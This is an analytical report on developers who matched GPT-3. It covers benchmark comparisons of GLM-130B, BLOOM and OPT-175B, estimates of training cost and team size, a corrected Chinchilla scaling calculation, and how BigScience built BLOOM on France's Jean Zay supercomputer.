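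Two of these leads look fragile. The LAMBADA comparison is for prompts without examples, and GLM-130B's score of about 80 percent is lower than GPT-3's score with examples. On MMLU, the size of the lead depends on the source used for GPT-3's score. OpenCodePapers' *multi task language understanding on mmlu*, a list of published results, gives GLM-130B 44.8 percent, GPT-3 39.7 and BLOOM 39.1. Those figures would put GLM-130B five points ahead of GPT-3, whereas a one-point lead implies that GPT-3 scored about 44 percent. Random guessing gets 25 percent, so none of the three models did well.

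In HELM, GLM-130B was less accurate overall than OPT-175B, which was meant only to match GPT-3. HELM may have slightly understated GLM-130B's ability. Liang and colleagues could not get from GLM-130B the probabilities that some scenarios require, so they could not test it on HellaSwag or on some of the search-ranking tasks. On all four scenarios where they varied the prompt's wording, it also did best with a non-standard prompt that introduced the model as an expert AI assistant. Even so, the evidence that GLM-130B is about as good as GPT-3 is stronger than the evidence that it is better.

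BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, compared it mainly with OPT-175B. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) tested the models on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, using the same five randomly chosen prompts for each task. BLOOM generally did worse than OPT-175B when the prompts contained no example. With one example, it did better on four tasks and matched OPT-175B on the other three.

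That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' average scores were close to chance on most of the seven tasks. Le Scao and colleagues attribute the success of individual prompts mainly to luck. The near-chance tasks included WSC and WiC, two of the four on which BLOOM led. These tasks probably could not show which model was better. OPT-175B did better than BLOOM on HELM, which used more tests and gave the models up to five examples.

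Cottier judged Jurassic-1 Jumbo to be similar to GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX-20B to be clearly worse. HELM's results are consistent with his view of GPT-NeoX-20B and roughly consistent with his view of Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which ranked just inside the top ten.

### Why similar compute gave different scores

HELM compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show how much any one difference mattered. Its results still fit some explanations better than others.

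The most obvious possible explanation is the mix of languages in the training data. BLOOM's training text covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. If a third of its 366 billion tokens were English, BLOOM was trained on about 120 billion English tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly English. What a model learns in one language carries over to others to some extent, or BLOOM would have done much worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that YaLM-100B may also have done poorly because a large share of its training text was Russian. That could plausibly explain part of the gap, but GLM-130B also split its training between two languages and ranked in the top ten, so YaLM-100B may have had some other problem as well.

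The quality of the training text probably matters too, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Liang and colleagues had a precise description of the training data for only two models in the table, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B. For most of the others, they could not tell whether the training data included some of the test questions, which would inflate those models' scores.

They did find that skill at predicting text was a poor guide to accuracy on the scenarios. GPT-NeoX-20B was among the best models at predicting text from the Pile, the collection EleutherAI had trained it on, but was outside the top ten for accuracy. This matters for a definition based on compute because the scaling laws behind Cottier's threshold relate compute to prediction error, and the relationship between prediction error and useful ability is much less regular when the models come from different developers.

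OPT-175B performed better than BLOOM even though its training was far less stable. BLOOM's error shot up only once during training, and the model quickly recovered. An unstable run takes more time and money, but this comparison gives no sign that it produces a worse model, provided that the engineers can go back to a good saved copy.

Instruction tuning seems to have made the largest difference. This further training teaches a model to follow instructions, often using examples people have written or answers people have rated. The most accurate model in HELM was text-davinci-002, OpenAI's instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, which won more than 90 percent of its comparisons with other models. It scored 62 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while no other model reached 40 percent.

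Anthropic's instruction-tuned model, with 52 billion parameters, was in the top three for accuracy, close behind Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. By the rule of six, the original training of Anthropic's model took about a seventh as much compute. Apart from smaller versions of OpenAI's model, Liang and colleagues had only two instruction-tuned models to compare, so they only suggest that instruction tuning helps. The gap in size makes that a strong suggestion.

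Some of the advantage may come from handling the test format better. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, OPT-175B and Anthropic's model were within three points of each other when each answer was scored separately. When all the answers appeared in one prompt, Anthropic's model scored 69.6 percent and OPT-175B 30.9. The gap is 11 points if each model is scored on its better format. Handling different formats is not the same as knowing more science, but it is useful because people generally want a language model that can answer a question however they phrase it.

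Instruction tuning also takes little compute. BigScience later tuned BLOOM on 13 billion tokens of mixed tasks, less than 4 percent of its original training data, and found that performance levelled off after one to six billion. By the time outsiders had matched the GPT-3 of 2020, OpenAI had moved well ahead of it with a method that didn't require a larger model. None of the open models in HELM had yet been trained much on human preferences.

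### Models that an English test cannot judge

HELM tests BLOOM in only one of its 46 languages, English, so its win rate there is little help to someone who needs a model for Vietnamese or Arabic. Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM's summaries in nine languages, but they had few other models of its size to compare them with. Google had reported results for PaLM on the same collection, though only for summaries in English. Le Scao and colleagues also had to adapt the scoring, because the usual program for comparing a summary with a reference text splits words in a way designed for English. The summary tests are a better match than HELM for what BigScience set out to build, but they don't show how BLOOM compares with GPT-3 in those languages.

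Models trained only on Chinese or Korean text could not be compared directly with GPT-3. An English test would mostly show that they had not learned English. Translating the test would change its difficulty and put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because it had seen little text in those languages. Average prediction error per token is not comparable between languages either, because they divide into tokens differently.

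Yuan 1.0 and HyperCLOVA did well on tests in their own languages, and both used training compute on a similar scale to GPT-3's, but it is still an educated guess that either is as good in its own language as GPT-3 is in English. There is even less evidence for two of the mixed projects. Huawei and its partners published no benchmark scores for the largest PanGu-α, and Baidu described ERNIE 3.0 Titan before it had finished training.

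### GPT-3's level as a standard today

GPT-3's level stopped being a demanding standard long ago. OpenCodePapers lists a score of 45.1 percent on MMLU for Flan-T5-Large, an instruction-tuned model that Google published in October 2022. That is slightly better than GLM-130B and better than either figure for GPT-3, though Flan-T5-Large has only 780 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as GPT-3. One exam does not show that it equals GPT-3 at writing or recalling facts, but it does show how early test scores had become less dependent on size. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a shorter successor to the original benchmark, included none of the seven models in the table. The original went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the documentation for Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. "GPT-3-scale" still usefully describes the size of a training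 job that an organisation managed to carry out, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone would want to use the resulting model in 2026.

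## What did it take in money, chips and people?

Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $33 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's copy, his estimate is $1.7 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Both figures cover only the final run and leave out trial runs and salaries.

Meta's logbook supports the OPT-175B estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the logbook's running time of 793.5 hours and price of $2,500 an hour, for a total of $1.98 million. Cottier was by then at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models.

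A company that already owns its chips can instead count only the value they lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value a year. On that basis, OPT-175B's final run cost about $700,000, including electricity. The hardware cost of GPT-3 was about $4 million for the whole project, including trial runs, a third of Cottier's earlier estimate for the final run alone. Cottier and colleagues consider such figures accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary AI chips.

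The lower figures are little help to an outsider without chips. An A100, the chip Meta used, cost $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues add 66 percent for the rest of the server and 23 percent for the network between servers, so Meta's 992 chips would have cost about $30 million to buy. An outsider who wanted to repeat Meta's run could rent the chips for about $2 million, or spend fifteen times as much to buy a cluster and still have it afterwards.

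### Why the copy cost a seventh as much

Cottier attributed the sevenfold fall mainly to better chips. OpenAI used V100s, which have a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP/s and 32 gigabytes of memory. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s and, in its larger version, 80 gigabytes of memory. In 2022 Google's cloud service charged about the same for either chip. Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100.

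Training OPT-175B cost an estimated one-seventh as much as training GPT-3, because it took fewer chip-hours and each one cost less. At 24.6 teraFLOP/s per chip, GPT-3 needed about 3.5 million chip-hours. Meta used 992 chips for 793.5 hours, or 787,000 chip-hours, which is 4.5 times fewer. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5. Better utilisation accounts for another 1.8, because OpenAI got 20 percent of peak speed out of its chips and Meta got 36 percent, not counting the repeated forward passes. Cottier's estimates put the price per chip-hour at $3.40 for GPT-3 and $2.16 for OPT-175B, a further factor of about 1.6.

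The faster chip explains much of the fall, but not all of it. The price component is the least certain because the GPT-3 estimate is a range.

Some of the gain in utilisation probably came from the A100's larger memory, which allows a model to be spread over fewer chips. Chips that share a model spend part of their time idle, waiting for data from the others, so using fewer of them helps. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, which would fill eleven V100s or five of the larger A100s, and training needs several times that much memory on top.

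Software helped too. OpenAI did not release the program it had used to train GPT-3. NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM, its own training code, in September 2019 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and in April 2021 its researchers and their partners explained how to extend it to thousands of chips. They combined three ways of dividing the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among several chips.
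- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips.
- Data parallelism trains several copies of the model on different text and combines what they learn.

The training algorithm keeps running averages for each parameter, and DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, saves memory by dividing them among the chips. The developers of Jurassic-1, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM used both DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM. Meta used code from Megatron-LM but, as far as Cottier could tell, not DeepSpeed.

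People disagree about how much skill these tools replaced. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. Cottier makes a similar claim about reproducing GPT-3 with the later version of the code. But Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that both tools were frustrating and slow to extend, though he was glad to have them and found Megatron-LM "really fast".

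Meta's experience is closer to Black's account. According to *OPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, Meta's code was the only known open program that could train a GPT-style model of at least 175 billion parameters on NVIDIA chips without pipeline parallelism. So Meta's engineers built a good deal themselves, even with Megatron-LM to draw on, and they still had to restart the run dozens of times. The free tools spared developers from inventing the methods, but developers still needed experienced engineers.

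### Trial runs and the team

Developers test their settings and code on smaller models before the main run, and some large runs fail. Cottier estimated that a project's total computing cost is two to five times that of the final run, with three as his best guess. He based this on his own judgement and that of a researcher at an industry laboratory. The researcher thought preliminary work would take at least half the total, and would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch spent ten times as much on it as on the final run.

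Cottier and colleagues later lowered the range to between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The smaller GPT-3 models alone took 4.5e22 FLOP, 14 percent as much as the largest. Meta's researchers put the total cost of OPT-175B at about twice that of the main run. If so, the project used about $4 million of computing.

He estimated that training a GPT-3-scale model by May 2022 would have taken a core team of about 10 people (range 4 to 20). The core team includes those who build the model and test it on the main benchmarks, but not those who study its biases or its effects on society. By this count, OPT-175B had a team of 11 and GPT-3 had 25. The lower end of the range comes from EleutherAI, where Black made most of the contributions to GPT-NeoX-20B and the next most active member contributed less than half as much.

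On average, about 40 percent of the contributors to such models worked on infrastructure in the projects Cottier studied. He counted anyone a paper credited with work on training systems, splitting the model across chips, or scaling and efficiency. He gave a range of 15 to 60 percent, which he widened by intuition because the calculated range seemed too narrow to him.

He also thought the team would need at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters. That is a small amount, but few people had any such experience in 2022.

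Salaries add a lot to the cost. Cottier roughly estimated $750,000 for ten engineers paid at $150,000 a year for six months. Good engineers might insist on contracts of one or two years, which would raise the total to between $1.5 million and $3 million, about as much as the computing. Cottier and colleagues studied GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra and estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost, or 19 to 33 percent excluding company shares. These percentages are rough because they had to guess how much time each person named on a paper had given to the project (for the first three models, typically a fifth of a full-time job).

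### Trading skill for money

Skilled teams waste less computing time, so they can train the same model on a smaller budget. Cottier expressed this in a formula:

budget = K × compute × rental price × D / U

K is total computing divided by the computing used in the final run. D is the price the team pays as a share of the full rental price, so a lower D means a bigger discount. U is utilisation.

Renting an A100 from Google cost $2.93 an hour. At its peak speed, the chip can do 312e12 × 3,600, or 1.12e18, operations an hour. GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would therefore cost about $820,000 at full speed, with no trial runs and no discount. Dividing that cost by a team's budget gives the value of U/(K × D) the team must reach, which Cottier treats as a measure of talent.

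| Computing budget | U/(K × D) needed | One way to reach it | Who could do it, in Cottier's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | U = 0.5, K = 2, D = 0.3 | only the top AI labs |
| $3 million | 0.27 | U = 0.4, K = 4, D = 0.35 | a start-up with at least $10 million and four engineers who each have a year's experience |
| $10 million | 0.08 | U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63 | four people with two years' experience between them |

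He assumed a value of 0.3 for D for a company that owns its chips, and 0.63 was Google's price for customers who committed for a year. His overall conclusions used wider ranges. A leading lab would need about $2 million ($0.5 million to $5 million) and the team of four about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million). He was more than 80 percent confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI belonged in the leading group, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu more than a 10 percent chance each. He was 70 percent confident in the conclusions as a whole.

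Meta's run can be used to check the $1 million budget. Its price of $2,500 an hour was 86 percent of Google's full rate, its utilisation was 36 percent, and its total cost was about twice that of the final run. That gives 0.36/(2 × 0.86), or about 0.21, a quarter of the value needed to stay within the budget. Meta's real cost may have been lower, since it could use its own data centres. But there is no documented case of anyone training a GPT-3 equivalent for $1 million by May 2022, and that row of the table shows what Cottier thought possible.

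EleutherAI did much better than the formula predicted. Its volunteers reached a utilisation of 0.375 and used only a third of their compute on preliminary work, so K was 1.5. At the one-year rental price, a team that did as well with GPT-3's compute would have needed about $2 million, the sum Cottier associated with the leading labs. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told him that the group had already trained several models of up to 6 billion parameters and "probably got a bit lucky". One run, perhaps a lucky one, at a third of GPT-3's compute is limited evidence, but it suggests that utilisation and trial runs depend on more than a team's standing in the industry.

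Cottier acknowledges that the formula is too simple, since utilisation does not rise in step with experience and a team short of time may have to spend more. It is also less useful for judging outsiders because it leaves out salaries, which matter more for a small project than a large one, and treats owning chips as a 70 percent discount. The discount is realistic, because $700,000 is about 30 percent of what Meta's chip-hours would have cost at Google's full rate, but only an organisation that has already spent tens of millions of dollars on chips can get it.

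### How much a better design would have saved

Cottier's calculation that a better-balanced model could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute relies on a formula that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model. DeepMind had fitted the formula to more than 400 models. It gives the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text. The other two terms shrink as N and T grow. With the constants printed in DeepMind's paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), GPT-3's predicted loss is about 2.00. The limited amount of training text contributes 0.25 of that, and the limited number of parameters contributes only 0.06.

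Cottier then looked for the cheapest combination of N and T with the same loss, which gave him the 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. He estimated that the run would cost $290,000 on the developer's own chips or $960,000 on chips rented at full price. He calculated correctly but used incorrect constants.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered DeepMind's data from the position and colour of each point in a published graph, and refitted the formula to 240 of the models. They found that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best answer, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

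With these constants, GPT-3's limited number of parameters adds 0.059 to its loss and its limited training text adds 0.132, for a total of 0.191. A model reaches a given loss with the least compute when α times the parameter term equals β times the text term. For a total of 0.191, that means 0.098 from parameters and 0.093 from text, which correspond to about 41 billion parameters and 0.78 trillion tokens. Training such a model takes 6 × 41 billion × 0.78 trillion, or 1.9e23 FLOP.

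| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed (Cottier's calculation) | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05e23 | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3e23 | 2.4 times |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9e23 | 1.6 times |

The refitted result is more believable because it agrees with what DeepMind did. It implies 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, while Cottier's answer implies 78. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch in DeepMind's fitted formula, which recommends about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts their correction and finds DeepMind's general advice on balancing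 parameters and text to be sound.

The 1.6-fold saving is uncertain. The largest models in DeepMind's data had little more than 16 billion parameters, so both GPT-3 and its 41-billion-parameter equivalent lie well outside the range the formula was fitted to. OpenAI also used different training text from DeepMind's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices in fitting such curves can lead to significantly different conclusions. Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute. By the refitted formula, Cottier's 15-billion-parameter model would have a loss only 1.4 percent higher than GPT-3's, but to match GPT-3 it would have to be trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, which would take more compute than GPT-3 used.

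The correction weakens one of Cottier's conclusions about outsiders. He thought that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 if it collected about a trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, a model the size of GPT-NeoX-20B would need about two trillion tokens and 2.5e23 FLOP, at least two and a half times the compute EleutherAI had used. The group would have needed much more donated computing time as well as more text.

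### Was compute the main barrier?

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle to training a GPT-3-scale model, followed by expertise. EleutherAI is his best evidence. Black told him that a lack of compute held its volunteers back more than a lack of talent. Cottier was 65 percent confident that, with enough chips, they could have matched GPT-3 by February 2022.

That argument works better for groups with skills but no money than for everyone else. Cottier guessed that at least thousands of companies and most states could afford the computing, yet only about ten developers had trained such a model by August 2022. Something other than price must have stopped the rest. Many had no reason to want their own model, and others could not have assembled the team. Google had the chips and the people but was less interested.

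His budget formula also makes it hard to say whether the cost of compute or the lack of skill is the bigger obstacle. An inexperienced team needs about five times as much money as a leading lab to train the same model. If it gives up because $10 million is too much, the cause could be either the cost of compute or the lack of skill that made the project so expensive.

Compute has since become much cheaper. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that 1e23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 rental prices. Cottier and colleagues use a trend in which a dollar buys 38 percent more computing each year. Starting from Meta's $1.98 million at the end of 2021, that trend implies that GPT-3's full training compute would cost about $460,000 in mid-2026, and 1e23 FLOP about $150,000. A calculation based on the H100, the A100's successor, gives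 a similar answer. The H100's peak speed is about 990 teraFLOP/s, so at 40 percent utilisation GPT-3's compute would take 221,000 chip-hours, which would cost $440,000 to $660,000 at an assumed 2025 rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Trial runs would still roughly double the bill.

As computing became cheaper, many more companies trained models of this scale but very few universities or public bodies did, which suggests that price was not their only obstacle. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, including a few for images, sound or games. Industry developed 71 of them, academic institutions two, government institutions two, and companies and academics together six.

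Another possible reason is that outsiders had less need to train a model once they could download one. Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024), in *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, counted 84 models of this scale that anyone could download. By 2024, a university with the money and the people might still have decided that training its own GPT-3-scale model was not worth the trouble.

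Compute therefore seems to have been the main barrier for volunteers and academics in 2020 to 2022, when a project cost several million dollars. For large companies and states, compute was one of several costs, and they could have paid for it. Cottier concluded more broadly that restricting access to compute is a promising way to slow the spread of such models. This approach is now hard to apply to GPT-3-scale models, but it may still apply to the most advanced ones. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for those models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

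### The forecast of 20 more developers

In 2022 Cottier predicted that about 20 more developers would train a GPT-3-like model by August 2024. He assumed that the threefold saving in his Chinchilla calculation would put such a model within reach of ten times as many organisations. About ten developers had already trained one, so this implied 100 more, which he cut to 20 because skilled people were scarce. He said he had spent less time on this estimate than on his others.

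With the corrected saving of 1.6 times, the same rule of thumb would give about 28 more developers, or about six after the same allowance for talent.

The number of models grew quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 32 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus another 94 that had probably passed that threshold but whose compute was unconfirmed. A later Epoch AI series for China alone rises from about 4 models in September 2022 to 81 in August 2024 and 169 in September 2025. That series shows about 65 Chinese models at the end of March 2024, whereas Rahman and colleagues had counted 19 for that date, so the early counts probably missed many models. Some models may also be on the wrong side of the threshold, because even the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three.

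These are counts of models rather than developers, and Meta alone had released a dozen by early 2024. But the forecast required only about one in five of the 95 confirmed models added after 2022 to come from a new developer. Rahman and colleagues name two Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek and Baichuan, among the developers. The largest downloadable model by training compute in their data was Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of these three developers was on the list at the end of 2022. Cottier's figure of 20 was probably reached and may well have been too low, though the saving he based it on was about half as large as he thought.

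## Who built BLOOM, and who paid for it?

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and its developers trained it on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people signed up to BigScience, the open collaboration that produced the model. The project appears to show that researchers, volunteers and a state can train a GPT-3-scale model without a large lab, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of those people the training needed and who employed them.

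### How BigScience began

The idea for BLOOM came from talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Requena worked for GENCI, the public body that provides France's research supercomputers. Lavallée worked for IDRIS, the computing centre that runs one of them, Jean Zay, for the national research organisation CNRS. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three discussed what Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 graphics chips could do for AI research. They soon decided to train a language model with around 100 billion parameters.

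The project formally began in January 2021 as an application for computing time, which GENCI granted. BigScience held a launch event in May 2021 and a closing workshop in May 2022, and released the model that July. The number of working groups grew from ten to 30. Some chose the architecture, collected text or wrote the training code, while others studied law and ethics or worked on biomedical and historical texts that had little to do with BLOOM.

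BigScience never became a legal entity, because setting one up would have taken too long. Staff at other companies could therefore join without their managers' formal approval. But BigScience could not pay contributors or buy licences for text, and most participants were volunteers. They worked mainly through Hugging Face's internal chat system and shared documents, and they made decisions by consensus. The working group chairs held a joint call every two weeks.

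Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released models, data and tools for 365 of the 1,200 people, who came from 38 countries. Only 24 participants answered a survey at the end, too few to represent the rest. Most of their suggestions for change were for more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier.

### Choosing a design

The architecture group had a budget of one million hours on A100 chips, so it could not test designs at full size. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead compared small models with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained most of these on 112 billion tokens, which takes 8.7e20 FLOP per model, about 1/440 of what BLOOM later needed. They measured each model's average accuracy on 27 English tasks, with no examples in the prompt. Random guessing would average 33.3 percent.

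The training text differed between some of the tests, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Choice | Average accuracy (percent) | What BLOOM used |
|---|---|---|
| How the model keeps track of word order | ALiBi 43.70, learned 41.71, rotary 41.46, none 41.23 | ALiBi |
| Activation function (a formula applied inside each layer) | SwiGLU 42.95, GELU 42.79 | GELU |
| Extra rescaling of the numbers entering the network | without 43.46, with 42.24 | with |
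| Languages in the training text | English only 41.72, thirteen languages 38.55 | 46 languages |

ALiBi weakens the connection between two tokens more the further apart they are, and it scored clearly higher. In the other three rows, BLOOM's developers used the option with the lower score. They chose GELU because SwiGLU seemed to slow training. They later traced the slowdown to a layer width that divided badly among the chip's processing units, and recommended SwiGLU to others.

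BLOOM's developers added the rescaling step because trial runs with 104 billion parameters had been unstable. They also switched to a different number format, which solved the problem, so the rescaling step, which reduced BLOOM's accuracy somewhat, may have been unnecessary.

Training on many languages lowered scores the most. The English-only model scored 8.4 points above chance and the multilingual one 5.3, so the margin shrank by more than a third. BigScience accepted this because it set out to build a multilingual model. A company that wanted to match GPT-3 in English would have chosen differently.

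These experiments made the design less risky but could not settle it. In their paper on the finished model, Le Scao and colleagues mention later evidence that networks start to behave differently above 6.7 billion parameters, and ask whether results from models with 1.3 billion parameters carry over to larger ones.

The group also measured how prediction error fell as compute rose, and used the trend to choose the model's size and the amount of training text. The trend matched the one Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. DeepMind published its Chinchilla results while BLOOM was already in training. They implied that BLOOM was far too large for its training text, which came to about two tokens per parameter, compared with DeepMind's 20. At DeepMind's ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.

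BigScience could not easily have changed its plans, because it had only about 341 billion tokens of text. It trained on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion.

### The training text

BigScience's text collection, ROOTS, holds 1.61 terabytes in 46 languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers began with eight widely spoken languages. They then expanded Swahili to cover the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to cover the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the text was cleaned.

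Volunteers found 252 sources at a series of events, and BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language. This was slow, and the hand-picked sources did not yield enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, so BigScience took the remaining 38 percent of the training text from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. The architecture group had found that an earlier version of OSCAR was a worse source of English than two alternatives.

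The languages are very unevenly represented:

| Part of ROOTS | Size (gigabytes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% |
| Chinese | 262 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% |
| Programming languages | 175 | 11% |
| 21 Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu | 0.4 | 0.02% |

BLOOM's 46 languages do not include German, Russian or Japanese. They do include Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, but ROOTS has only 170 kilobytes of text in it, about as much as a short book. The list is therefore a better guide to who took part than to which languages BLOOM can handle.

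### The run on Jean Zay

BigScience trained BLOOM for about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips, housed in 48 servers of eight chips each, with four more servers as spares. The training program, Megatron-DeepSpeed, combined Megatron-LM with DeepSpeed and used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism.

The rule of six gives the training compute:

6 × 176.2 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens = 3.87e23 FLOP

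That is 23 percent more than GPT-3's 3.14e23, and nearly four times the threshold for a GPT-3-scale model.

Le Scao and colleagues report that the run used 1,082,990 chip-hours. For 384 chips, that would mean 117 days, which is longer than the run lasted. If the total also includes the 32 spare chips, it comes to 108 days, which fits the run's actual length. The 384 training chips would then have worked for almost exactly the planned one million hours.

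Le Scao and colleagues reached 156 teraFLOP/s per chip, half of the A100's peak, in their fastest configuration. That figure includes the repeated forward passes that save memory, which the rule of six leaves out. Dividing 3.87e23 FLOP by a million chip-hours gives an average of about 107 teraFLOP/s, or 34 percent of peak. Meta got 36 percent from the same type of chip with OPT-175B, so BLOOM's small engineering team was almost as efficient on a public machine as a large lab.

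BLOOM's run also went much more smoothly than Meta's, which had needed dozens of manual restarts. One or two chips failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically and the program saved its progress every three hours. If each failure wiped out an average of an hour and a half of work, failures wasted only 1 or 2 percent of the run. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused longer stoppages of five to ten hours. The model's error rose sharply only once.

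Some of this stability came from what BigScience learned when it failed to train a 104-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay's older V100 chips. Those runs broke down and could not be recovered. The team suspected float16, a number format whose narrow range makes large values overflow. The newer, faster A100s could use bfloat16, which covers a much wider range at lower precision, and the problem went away.

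### What the state's contribution was worth

Cottier valued the computing grant at about $3.4 million, based on a published figure of €3 million. That is roughly what an outsider would have paid to rent the chips for the final run. Divided by the run's chip-hours, it comes to $3.14 an hour, slightly more than the $2.93 Google charged for an A100 at full price.

The grant probably cost the French state less than that. The method that Cottier and colleagues later used for OPT-175B implies that 416 A100s, with their servers and network, would have cost about $13 million to buy and lost about $1.1 million in value during the run. The run's 433 megawatt-hours of electricity add little to the cost.

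Neither figure includes the preliminary work. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run produced 37 percent of the carbon emissions from all of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay. If computing was roughly proportional to emissions, the whole project used about 2.7 times as much computing as the final run, close to Cottier's original best guess of three times for such projects. The total contribution may have been worth considerably more than $3.4 million at rental prices, although much of the early work ran on older, cheaper chips.

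Public money also paid some of the people who built BLOOM. IDRIS staff supported the training throughout, and the French national research agency funded several of the academics who worked on the text and the evaluation.

Hugging Face has not published what it spent. It provided staff, storage for the whole project, and computing for development and for part of the training of smaller BLOOM models. The design study lists eight authors from the company. If each had worked half-time on the project for 18 months, at the $150,000 a year that Cottier assumed for an engineer, their pay would have come to $900,000. The real figure could easily be twice or half as much, not counting managers. The state probably spent more than the company did.

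### How many people did it take?

The BLOOM paper by Le Scao and colleagues names hundreds of contributors and sorts them by the kind of work they did. It lists 28 people under engineering, which covers the code and infrastructure for training BLOOM on Jean Zay, and 22 under architecture and training objective. It also lists 35 major contributors, who were indispensable or gave the project more than a fifth of their time.

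Stas Bekman, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Cottier he thought there were a few dozen people in the modelling group and "probably three" in the group that handled engineering and production. Sid Black of EleutherAI had suggested to Cottier that Bekman was the main person driving the project.

Only five of the 28 people the paper lists under engineering are also among its major contributors: Bekman, Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang, Niklas Muennighoff and Olatunji Ruwase. The first four give Hugging Face as their affiliation in the design study, and Ruwase is a DeepSpeed developer at Microsoft. Bekman's count of three is close to the paper's five, considering that he was answering from memory and that the paper's list of major contributors covers any kind of work.

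The remaining 23 include Requena and Lavallée, who had arranged the computing, as well as IDRIS staff and people who gave occasional help. Several came from the companies that made the software. For its training program and the methods behind it, the BLOOM paper cites five papers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and their partners. Their first authors are all on the engineering list: Mohammad Shoeybi, Deepak Narayanan, Jeff Rasley, Samyam Rajbhandari and Shaden Smith. The list does not show how much time any of them gave, but BigScience evidently had help from people who had written the tools.

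The modelling work was more widely shared. The design study has 19 authors, 11 of them from outside Hugging Face, including people at EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI and five universities. Four of the five lead authors worked for Hugging Face, and the fifth for LightOn, a French AI company. The two supervisors were Julien Launay, from LightOn and a Paris physics laboratory, and Iz Beltagy, from the Allen Institute.

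| Contributor | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| GENCI, CNRS and IDRIS | Computing time and technical support on Jean Zay |
| Hugging Face | The initiative, most of the core engineers, project managers, storage and some computing |
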